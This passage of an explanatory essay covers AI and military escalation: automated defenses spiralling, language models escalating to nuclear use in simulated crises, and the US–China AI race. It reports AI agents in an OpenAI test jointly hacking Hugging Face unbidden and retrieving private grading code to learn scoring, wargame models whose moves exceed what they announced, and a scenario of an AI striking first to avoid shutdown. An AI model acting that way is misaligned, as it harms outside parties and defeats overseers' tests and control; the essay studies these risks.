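Both sides in those accidents were allies, so the deaths did not lead to escalation, as the death of a Chinese or Russian pilot might have. The Army corrected the faults and changed its training, as Horowitz's argument would predict, but only after the system had killed three people. His objection is strongest for nuclear weapons, where a government with secure submarines gains little from deciding faster. Ship and air defense crews, by contrast, have already handed some authority to automated systems because they would lose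 if they didn't.

### Systems that nobody has tested together

An army can test its own system but cannot test it against a rival's, because the rival keeps its software secret. Suppose two countries' automated border defenses each answer a hostile act with one that is 10 percent stronger. Each would probably pass its own country's tests, since a 10 percent margin looks proportionate. When they face each other, each system's response is 21 percent stronger than its last, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

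If each side answers with 10 percent more than it received, the exchange escalates with every round of one response from each side. If a round takes a day, the exchange is almost four times as intense after a week, and ministers have had that week to stop it. If a round takes a second, the exchange is more than 90,000 times as intense after one minute. If each side answers with 10 percent less than it received, the exchange dies out at either speed. The same arithmetic applies to Jervis's arms race, but there may be nobody monitoring the total when automated systems react to each other.

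A border clash could not escalate at machine speed for long, because physical weapons run out and drones need time to fly. Code is easier to copy than a missile, so runaway exchanges are more plausible between computer networks than between armies.

The strict military testing that Horowitz points to is good protection against a system that fails by itself. It helps less when systems react to each other, because systems that work as designed can still interact badly, as the trading programs did in 2010. People have some protection because they can follow vague orders. Scharre gives the example of a soldier who may use force in self-defense but must not start a war. The soldier cannot say exactly what that means, but will usually hesitate at the right moment. Scharre doubts that a machine would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that it might.

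In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. No one had ordered the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), a report by an independent organization that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, on July 19 five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

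The case differs from a flash war because all the agents belonged to one company, OpenAI, which was testing their ability to hack, and the victim was an American business that could go to court. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." In November, California sued OpenAI, arguing that its safeguards were inadequate and the attack was foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

But the break-in shows that hundreds of automated systems can jointly attack an outsider without being told to. If the agents had chosen a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion by a leading American AI company's systems. OpenAI could have truthfully said that nobody ordered it, but Chinese officials could not have relied on that statement, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would have said the same thing.

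### No time to signal or interpret

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai considered this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Both took part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that has met since 2019. According to The Straits Times, one danger they discussed is that a country's AI could detect suspicious activity on a network and automatically take defensive action. The other country sees the action but not the reason for it, takes it for an attack, and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

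Sisson pointed out that an automated system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be controlled by a hacker. To a rival state, any of these can look like something the system's government ordered. As in the cybersecurity dilemma, states can misread each other's intentions, but here either side has less time to find its mistake.

Part of the difficulty is that the evidence available quickly can be weak. Suppose officials find hostile code in a military network and think it equally likely that the rival's leaders ordered the attack and that an automated system acted alone. They call the rival, which denies ordering it. An innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would do so 95 times in 100, so the chance that the attack was deliberate falls only from 50 percent to about 49. If the rival instead withdraws its code and shuts down the system that sent it, which an innocent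 government might do nine times in ten and a guilty one only one time in ten, the chance falls to 10 percent. This evidence is much stronger, but takes hours or days to produce.

Scharre made the same point about the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Soviet leaders could have called the Pentagon to ask whether it had launched missiles, but if it had, it would have lied. Horowitz agrees that it is hard to signal that an incident caused by software was an accident. He also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slower, deliberate reasoning, and notes that leaders under pressure rely more on the quick kind.

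His counterargument about early warning, that faster detection could give leaders more time, may also apply to computer networks. Software could trace an intrusion in minutes, where American investigators took weeks in 1998, and might find that the culprit was a teenager or a faulty program. This would help most when the evidence is on computers the victim controls, and less in judging what a foreign government intended, which the victim's records don't show.

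Officials can also choose to wait. Governments have put up with years of hacking without going to war, and most damage to computers is repairable. A government that finds its electricity company under automated attack could disconnect the company's network and investigate. Waiting is much harder if the intrusion is in nuclear command and control, because a leader may fear that the ability to retaliate will be gone within the hour. An exchange between automated defenses is therefore dangerous mainly when it reaches systems that a government cannot do without. Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure.

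### The fear of losing too fast

AI could also affect nuclear policy even if it were used only in conventional forces. If software let one army find and hit targets much faster than the other could respond, the weaker side might fear losing the war before its leaders had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. Horowitz writes that this fear could give governments a reason to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation.

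He also gives the best reply, which is that nuclear war plans usually assume the conventional fighting has already gone badly, so even a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He allows an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because an attack meant only to win the conventional war could cut off the nuclear forces too.

His reply is less comforting than it sounds, because planning for conventional defeat can itself lead a state to adopt a riskier nuclear posture. During the Cold War, NATO countered the threat of Soviet tanks by placing thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, many near the likely front. Pakistan did something similar, and AI played no part in the decision. After India began planning for rapid, limited invasions, Pakistan developed the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for use against advancing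 troops. Pakistan says its national leadership keeps control of the weapons, but a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers has to be near the fighting to be useful, and its commanders might have to choose between firing it and losing it.

AI would add to this fear only if it made conquest faster, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Ukraine, both armies used more drones than in any earlier war, yet the front moved slowly for years. Drones made it dangerous to gather tanks and troops for an attack, because the other side could usually see them. In Jervis's terms, cheap drones that watch a front line strengthen the defense, and a government protected by them has less reason to use nuclear weapons early.

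AI may favor the attacker in an air campaign. Software that finds targets faster helps an attacker that already controls the sky, which could destroy air defenses, airfields and command posts within days without sending in troops. A country that expects that kind of war with the United States, as North Korea does, has reason to worry about American AI even if drones would help it hold its border.

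## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials who fear a quick defeat and have little time to decide about nuclear weapons might ask a chatbot for advice. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write, summarize and reason in ordinary language. Armed forces are already trying them out. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for AI that helps commanders plan. One of them, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operations plans and run automated wargames for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes wargames in which intelligence officers make decisions with the help of AI assistants.

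Kenneth Payne, a professor of defense studies at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos," but that models already shape human strategists' discussions. Nobody outside government can watch a model advise a leader in a real crisis, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries.

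### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in games where copies of the same model ran eight invented countries at once. Each game began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up their arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models' written reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, said in OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay," the general who ran the Strategic Air Command in the 1950s.

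That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and 214 national security experts play the same game, a fictional crisis over Taiwan in which a new American automated weapon misfired and killed Chinese personnel. The models and the human teams agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no clear difference to its choices. The game offered no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

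Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The studies are now useful mainly for the questions they raised, which later experiments have examined in much more capable systems.

### Payne's tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

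On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it announced. Neither side saw the other's announcement or move until both had chosen.

The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear strikes on the enemy's capital and cities. The program gave each move a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the moves. The side whose move had the higher number gained territory, roughly in proportion to the difference, and a five-point lead in territory won the game.

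A move at the nuclear level also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a move one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident, so its opponent faced the same problem as a government that sees an attack and cannot tell whether anyone ordered it.

Tactical nuclear weapons are for military targets in or near the fighting, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland. The table counts appearances, 14 for each model, because a model that played against itself appeared on both sides.

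| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Games won against the other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

In 20 of 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, a 40-turn game in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. By comparison, in the wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran with human teams, no group used nuclear weapons more than 21 percent of the time, although those teams wrote a single plan and never faced a live opponent.

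The 95 percent figure may count some threats as nuclear use, because the ladder ranks a threat to destroy the enemy's cities (850) above a real tactical strike (450). It is also a share of games, which makes nuclear use look more common than a share of moves would. The models made about 650 moves, and Payne counted 28 at 450 or higher before a game's last turn. Even if every final move was also that high, the total would be about 11 percent of all moves, which is still a lot given that no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

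Eight of the available moves were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model used any of them in 21 games. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or 6.9 percent of all moves. Opponents seldom backed down after a nuclear-level move, a category that included announcements and deployments as well as strikes. They chose a less escalatory move on the next turn in only 25 percent of the 268 cases, and in 18 percent of cases after tactical nuclear use.

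### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine games had no time limit except a 40-turn cap. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Claude and Gemini behaved much the same in both kinds of game, but GPT-5.2 escalated further when there was a deadline. Without a deadline, the median of its highest move in each game was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without using them. With a deadline, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one.

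GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," then won the game with a limited nuclear strike.

The deadlines may not explain all of the change, because they came with particular stories. In one, whoever hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another, the enemy meant to overthrow the player's government. Payne acknowledges this problem, but he also mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 got the annihilation story without an enforced deadline and still held back, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Running every scenario with and without an enforced deadline would be a cleaner test.

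Payne's explanation is that companies train models on human ratings, and that people prefer answers that avoid aggression. This training may have given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the certainty of defeat could overcome. The guess is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI does not publish its training details.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated its move, which was a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of the scenario about annihilation. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online forum post, argued that Payne's choices about accidents had influenced all the headlines about the study.

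Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, about what the accident rule would produce regardless of who was playing. An average game had about 15 nuclear-level moves. If each has a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is 79 percent, and at 15 percent it is 91 percent. In these cases the program had changed the models' moves, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reported that the models had gone beyond what their own reasoning called for.

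### Recognizing a spiral

Some of the models' written reasoning resembled Jervis's. In the annihilation scenario, players read in the prompt that the enemy was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the earlier formula, this meant that *p* was high and *a* was much smaller than *b*, so striking first looked better. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by pulling back and noted that the intelligence behind the warning was only moderately reliable. On the fourth turn it wrote that each side might be misreading the other's defensive preparations in "a classic security dilemma spiral," and de-escalated. It eventually won the game.

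In a game against itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and that going further risked catastrophe. It then ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, because otherwise every rival would see "that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." This reasoning echoes a warning in the scenario that if the established power backed down, it would set off challenges around the world. Claude recognized the spiral but still had to judge whether the other side would take restraint as reassurance or as weakness.

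Opponents in these games usually took restraint for weakness, as rivals do in Jervis's deterrence model. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then did so, and its opponents concluded that they could safely attack. Claude was harder to read. At low levels of conflict, its moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but between 200 and 500 on the ladder they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see its record for the last five turns and still failed to adjust.

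### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, one side was always the designated aggressor and one side's gain was the other's loss, so it was not a pure security dilemma, in which both sides could be safe if they trusted each other. A model that chose a less escalatory move than its opponent lost ground, and deaths did not affect the score. Nuclear war counted as a shared disaster only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model that made concessions would therefore have been playing badly.

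League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a smaller test without such a contest. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had an old border dispute. The models playing them set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The crisis ended without war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. It also ended without war when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

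In Glaser's terms, the third version made Red greedy. Giving Red a more threatening arsenal had not been enough to start a war, which fits Schweller's argument that greedy states usually cause serious conflict. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also had no fixed goals and used freely written moves, and they say they do not know which difference mattered.

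*Age of LLM* (2026) is another example of how rules shape results. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, played a strategy game that could end in peace or in victory by nuclear attack, conquest or ultimatum. Nuclear attacks decided 28 of 36 matches (78 percent), and one match ended in peace. In 18 earlier matches, under rules that made conquest harder, every winner used nuclear weapons. The rules do not explain everything, because few models won by conquest even though successful conquests took only 12 turns on average, compared with 19 for nuclear victories.

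### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues built a test with no opponent or winner. The test came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and Scale AI, a company whose products include planning tools for the American military. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the wording and the country that the model advised. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, for about 380,000 answers.

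On escalation, each model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

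The models often answered the same prompt differently. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with five matching answers on 25 percent of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 percent, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

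Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a certain question. An official who asks once will probably not see that answer, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An adviser who already wanted to threaten nuclear use could keep asking until the model agreed, then show the president only that answer.

The country also made a large difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. This may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias, since Pakistan's strategy involves threatening early nuclear use. In a sample of answers written for China, a quarter mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences that made the danger sound worse and suggested a nuclear strike had less effect,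 raising the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

Multiple-choice questions leave out options a real adviser might suggest, such as calling an ally or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers to escalation questions. Across all subjects tested, 40 answers proposed an alternative, but most of these resembled the original options with conditions attached. Eight proposals were more restrained than the model's usual answer, and four were more forceful.

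### Reasoning in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) studied how a model's advice changes with language. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win the contest at once, and Beta could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, without mentioning civilians or morality. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

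The table shows how often three of the models launched, out of 30 runs each, with the prompt in English and in Japanese.

| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6: English / Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1: English / Japanese | GPT-5.2: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Level with Beta | 93% / 17% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning easily | 40% / 0% | 53% / 13% | 100% / 97% |

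The three Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 were more restrained in Japanese than in English in at least some positions. The other five models launched in most runs regardless of language. Switching from English could also make a model less cautious. When Alpha was winning easily, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every run in French and Portuguese, but in 53 percent of runs in English.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. When Alpha was winning easily and the prompt was in English, the model launched 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. Another Claude model had done the translating, but translation errors cannot explain this gap because the prompt was in English both times. Telling the model to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so the instruction had a large effect even when the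 language did not change.

Claude mentioned moral costs and civilian lives far more often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is shaped by the memory of the atomic bombings, although the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. It is unclear from the study whether the words reflect a different way of reasoning or merely justify a choice the model would have made anyway. The study also had no human players for comparison.

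### Why one model gives different advice

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies from 2026, so its results show how much the test matters.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win a contest of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | Win a contest of 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
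| Touchent | Make a last move against a country that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference arises because a player has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a single game. If the chance is 2 percent on each turn, the chance of nuclear use during a 22-turn game is 36 percent. The rate of 17 percent in Payne's open-ended games is therefore no higher than the benchmark would suggest. But the same chance per turn would produce nuclear use in only about 20 percent of 11-turn games, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. The stakes must account for most of the rest. GPT-5.2 could recommend restraint without penalty in the benchmark, while restraint often meant losing in the games with deadlines. In Touchent's game, there was no penalty for a launch.

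Newer models are not always more restrained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, nearly always launched in Touchent's game when Alpha was losing.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation. Models learn from published writing, which on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. In public, governments also exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they discuss their doubts in private. A model therefore learns much more about how to threaten than about how to accept defeat.

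League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game matter more than the texts a model learned from. Touchent's experiment shows that goals cannot be the whole explanation, because the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 percent while the rules, scenario and model stayed the same. Both probably matter, since the goal defines success and the text a model learned from affects what it attends to during play.

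### Advice to a real leader

Panda and Reddie point out that these games provide data on language models, not on how people behave in a crisis. The games also provide little evidence of how people would respond to a model's advice. A president may ignore a model's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike, and none of the 2026 studies tested whether a model's recommendation changed an official's decision.

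The more realistic danger is that models will recommend nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues found that models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons but fairly often recommended threatening to use them. A nuclear threat looks moderate on a list that also includes a nuclear strike, but the rival has to take it seriously. If staff on both sides use models that regularly list nuclear threats among the options, each government may come to see the other as more aggressive than it is, even though a person decides to make each threat.

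Time pressure could make advisers rely on models when they are least dependable. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, said that planners may have stronger incentives to use AI when events move very fast, although it is uncertain how much militaries already rely on it for real decisions. GPT-5.2 escalated most under a deadline, and automation bias would make its recommendation harder to question. Opponents' forecasts of its moves also failed under deadlines. With one turn left in a game, Claude was far ahead and predicted that GPT-5.2 would do no more than stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened strategic nuclear attack and won.

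Models could also help leaders avoid a spiral. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to help human players think through how an adversary might respond. A warning like Claude's remark that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations could have helped Acheson and his colleagues in 1949. A model can be useful in this way without choosing well, as long as the reader treats its answer as one possible view of the rival.

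Ministries can also test a model before they rely on it. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends asking each question several times, shuffling the options, and changing the country and the wording to see whether the advice changes. It warns that passing such tests would not by itself show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions. Ministries would need to test the system their staff actually use, since added instructions and secret documents could change the answers. Payne's results suggest including a deadline and a losing position in the tests, because GPT-5.2 had looked restrained until it faced both.

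## The race between the United States and China for advanced AI

A ministry can test how its own language models behave under a deadline or in a losing position, but it cannot test a model that a rival keeps secret. American companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Chinese companies are only months behind them. Superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly everything, might soon follow, because AGI could help design its successors.

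Some strategists think the first country to control superintelligence could dominate all others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma. A government that believed superintelligence could bring such dominance would fear a rival's research, whatever its purpose.

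### Telling AI apart and counting it

Jervis thought that states could arm without alarming one another if outsiders could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is hard to do with advanced AI, because a model that repairs a company's software can also look for flaws in a foreign power grid, and the data center looks the same in both cases. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to regard Anthropic as part of the American military.

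Alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, is easier to recognize as harmless than some other AI work because no government gains if a rival loses control of a powerful system. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share this research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

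AI capability is also harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Satellites can find large data centers, which give off too much heat to hide easily, but the number of chips inside is a poor guide to what the owner can do with them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. If two countries have 100,000 chips each and one finds a training method that needs half as much computing, that country can do the work of 200,000 chips. After two more such discoveries it can do the work of 800,000, without adding any buildings that satellites could detect.

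Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so American analysts can examine them far more closely than they could examine a Soviet missile. But analysts can't do this with unpublished models, and Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of even the published ones are imprecise and often misleading. They worry that two governments could interpret the same evidence differently and go to war, each expecting to win.

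### Attack and defense

The best evidence that AI favors defense is still the slow-moving front in Ukraine, where drones have made massed armored attacks "ruinously expensive" (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*). If a tank costs $5 million and a defender needs 20 drones at $1,000 each to destroy it, the defender spends less than half a cent for each dollar of tank destroyed. Even if jamming raises the number of drones to 500, the defender spends ten cents. By Jervis's arithmetic, an arms race on those terms should die out quickly.

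The same technology also helps attackers. Ukraine's Avengers software, which scans drone video, was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computers that recognize a target during the final approach. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) considers four contests that AI could reshape: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the report suggests that cheap uncrewed systems may favor "affordable mass" and the industrial powers that can produce it. If so, drones could make a front line harder to break while pushing governments to outproduce their rivals.

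The arguments that AI favors attack mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, design a missile defense that lets nothing through, or invent new biological weapons. James Fearon replied, in an essay for RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The physics of the ocean supports his argument in the case of submarines. But nobody can be sure what a system much cleverer than people would find, and Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

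On this evidence, whether AI favors offense or defense in Jervis's framework depends on the weapon and the decade, but observers can almost never tell offense from defense. How dangerous AI is therefore depends heavily on which side leaders believe it favors. They can observe how drones perform in trench warfare, but their beliefs about superintelligence rest on forecasts.

### Whether this is an arms race

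In September 2026 Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. In 2024 a congressional commission on China had recommended a program to acquire AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the White House had titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

Most scholars in Hatz's review reject the term "arms race" for the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Electricity and computers also changed warfare, but countries mainly wanted them for other reasons. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was growing far more slowly than weapons spending does in real arms races, and that the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. Spending on autonomous weapons has since risen in several countries, which weakens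 that part of his argument. Scholars do accept that an arms race could occur in military uses of AI.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that competition over AI is a race only if the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough for "complete world domination". They point out that nobody talks about a race for economic growth, because a country that falls behind can catch up later. They doubt that AI would give the leader such an advantage, and they think that no race has begun.

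China's public behavior gives them some support. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that people and organizations associated with the United States had constructed almost the entire story of such an effort. Many of these people work for technology companies that lobby against regulation. The Air Force similarly stood to gain from its high estimates of Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap.

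But a self-interested warning can still be true, and China has reasons to hide a program if it has one. China's top laboratories describe their work as serving a national goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. The United States has also been inconsistent, since it has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China.

Advocates of racing tend to think that a country should race no matter what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 points for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do and 0 for holding back while the other races. They argue that this model leaves out the dangers of racing, such as war, misuse and losing control of AI.

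Suppose those dangers cost both countries 1.5 points whenever at least one of them races, since a catastrophe would not stop at a border.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become Jervis's stag hunt, in which both countries do best if neither races. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race. With these invented numbers, it should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. Rendall and colleagues therefore worry about American talk of a race even if China is not in one, because the talk could convince Chinese leaders that the United States is racing and so give them a reason to start.

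### From a decisive lead to preventive war

A country that thinks it is about to lose a race might attack the leader. In Rendall and colleagues' account, this could happen if each generation of AI systems builds a better one faster, because a lead of a few months could then become an enormous advantage. The trailing government might expect its rival to neutralize its nuclear weapons, and it could not rely on the rival's promise to leave it alone. States that feared such a shift in power have started preventive wars, and the trailing government might decide to destroy its rival's data centers while it still could.

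The danger would be greatest if the lagging government could see that its rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A crisis there would threaten the supply of computing power as well as Taiwan itself.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start such a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to end the program. Above all, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

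Doubts about whether superintelligence is feasible weaken the case for attacking a rival's AI program. Suppose a leader rates domination by a rival as a loss of 80 and nuclear war as a loss of 100, and thinks that bombing the rival's data centers carries a 20 percent risk of nuclear war. If the bombing would certainly end the program, it looks better than waiting once the chance of domination passes 25 percent. If it would work only half the time, the threshold rises to about 42 percent. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will put the chance far below either threshold. But this protection is fragile, because leaders have a reason to raise their estimate with each impressive new model, and Trump already speaks as though the winner will take everything.

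Rendall and colleagues consider losing control of AI a more serious danger than defeat or war. They describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might then want to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that rivals could keep the peace by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the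 project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. To control escalation, it also recommends agreed ladders of response, inspections, and building data centers far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

Mutual sabotage works only if rivals can detect a dangerous AI project, can stop it, and can convince others that they would. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compared this plan with nuclear deterrence on seven points.

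| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
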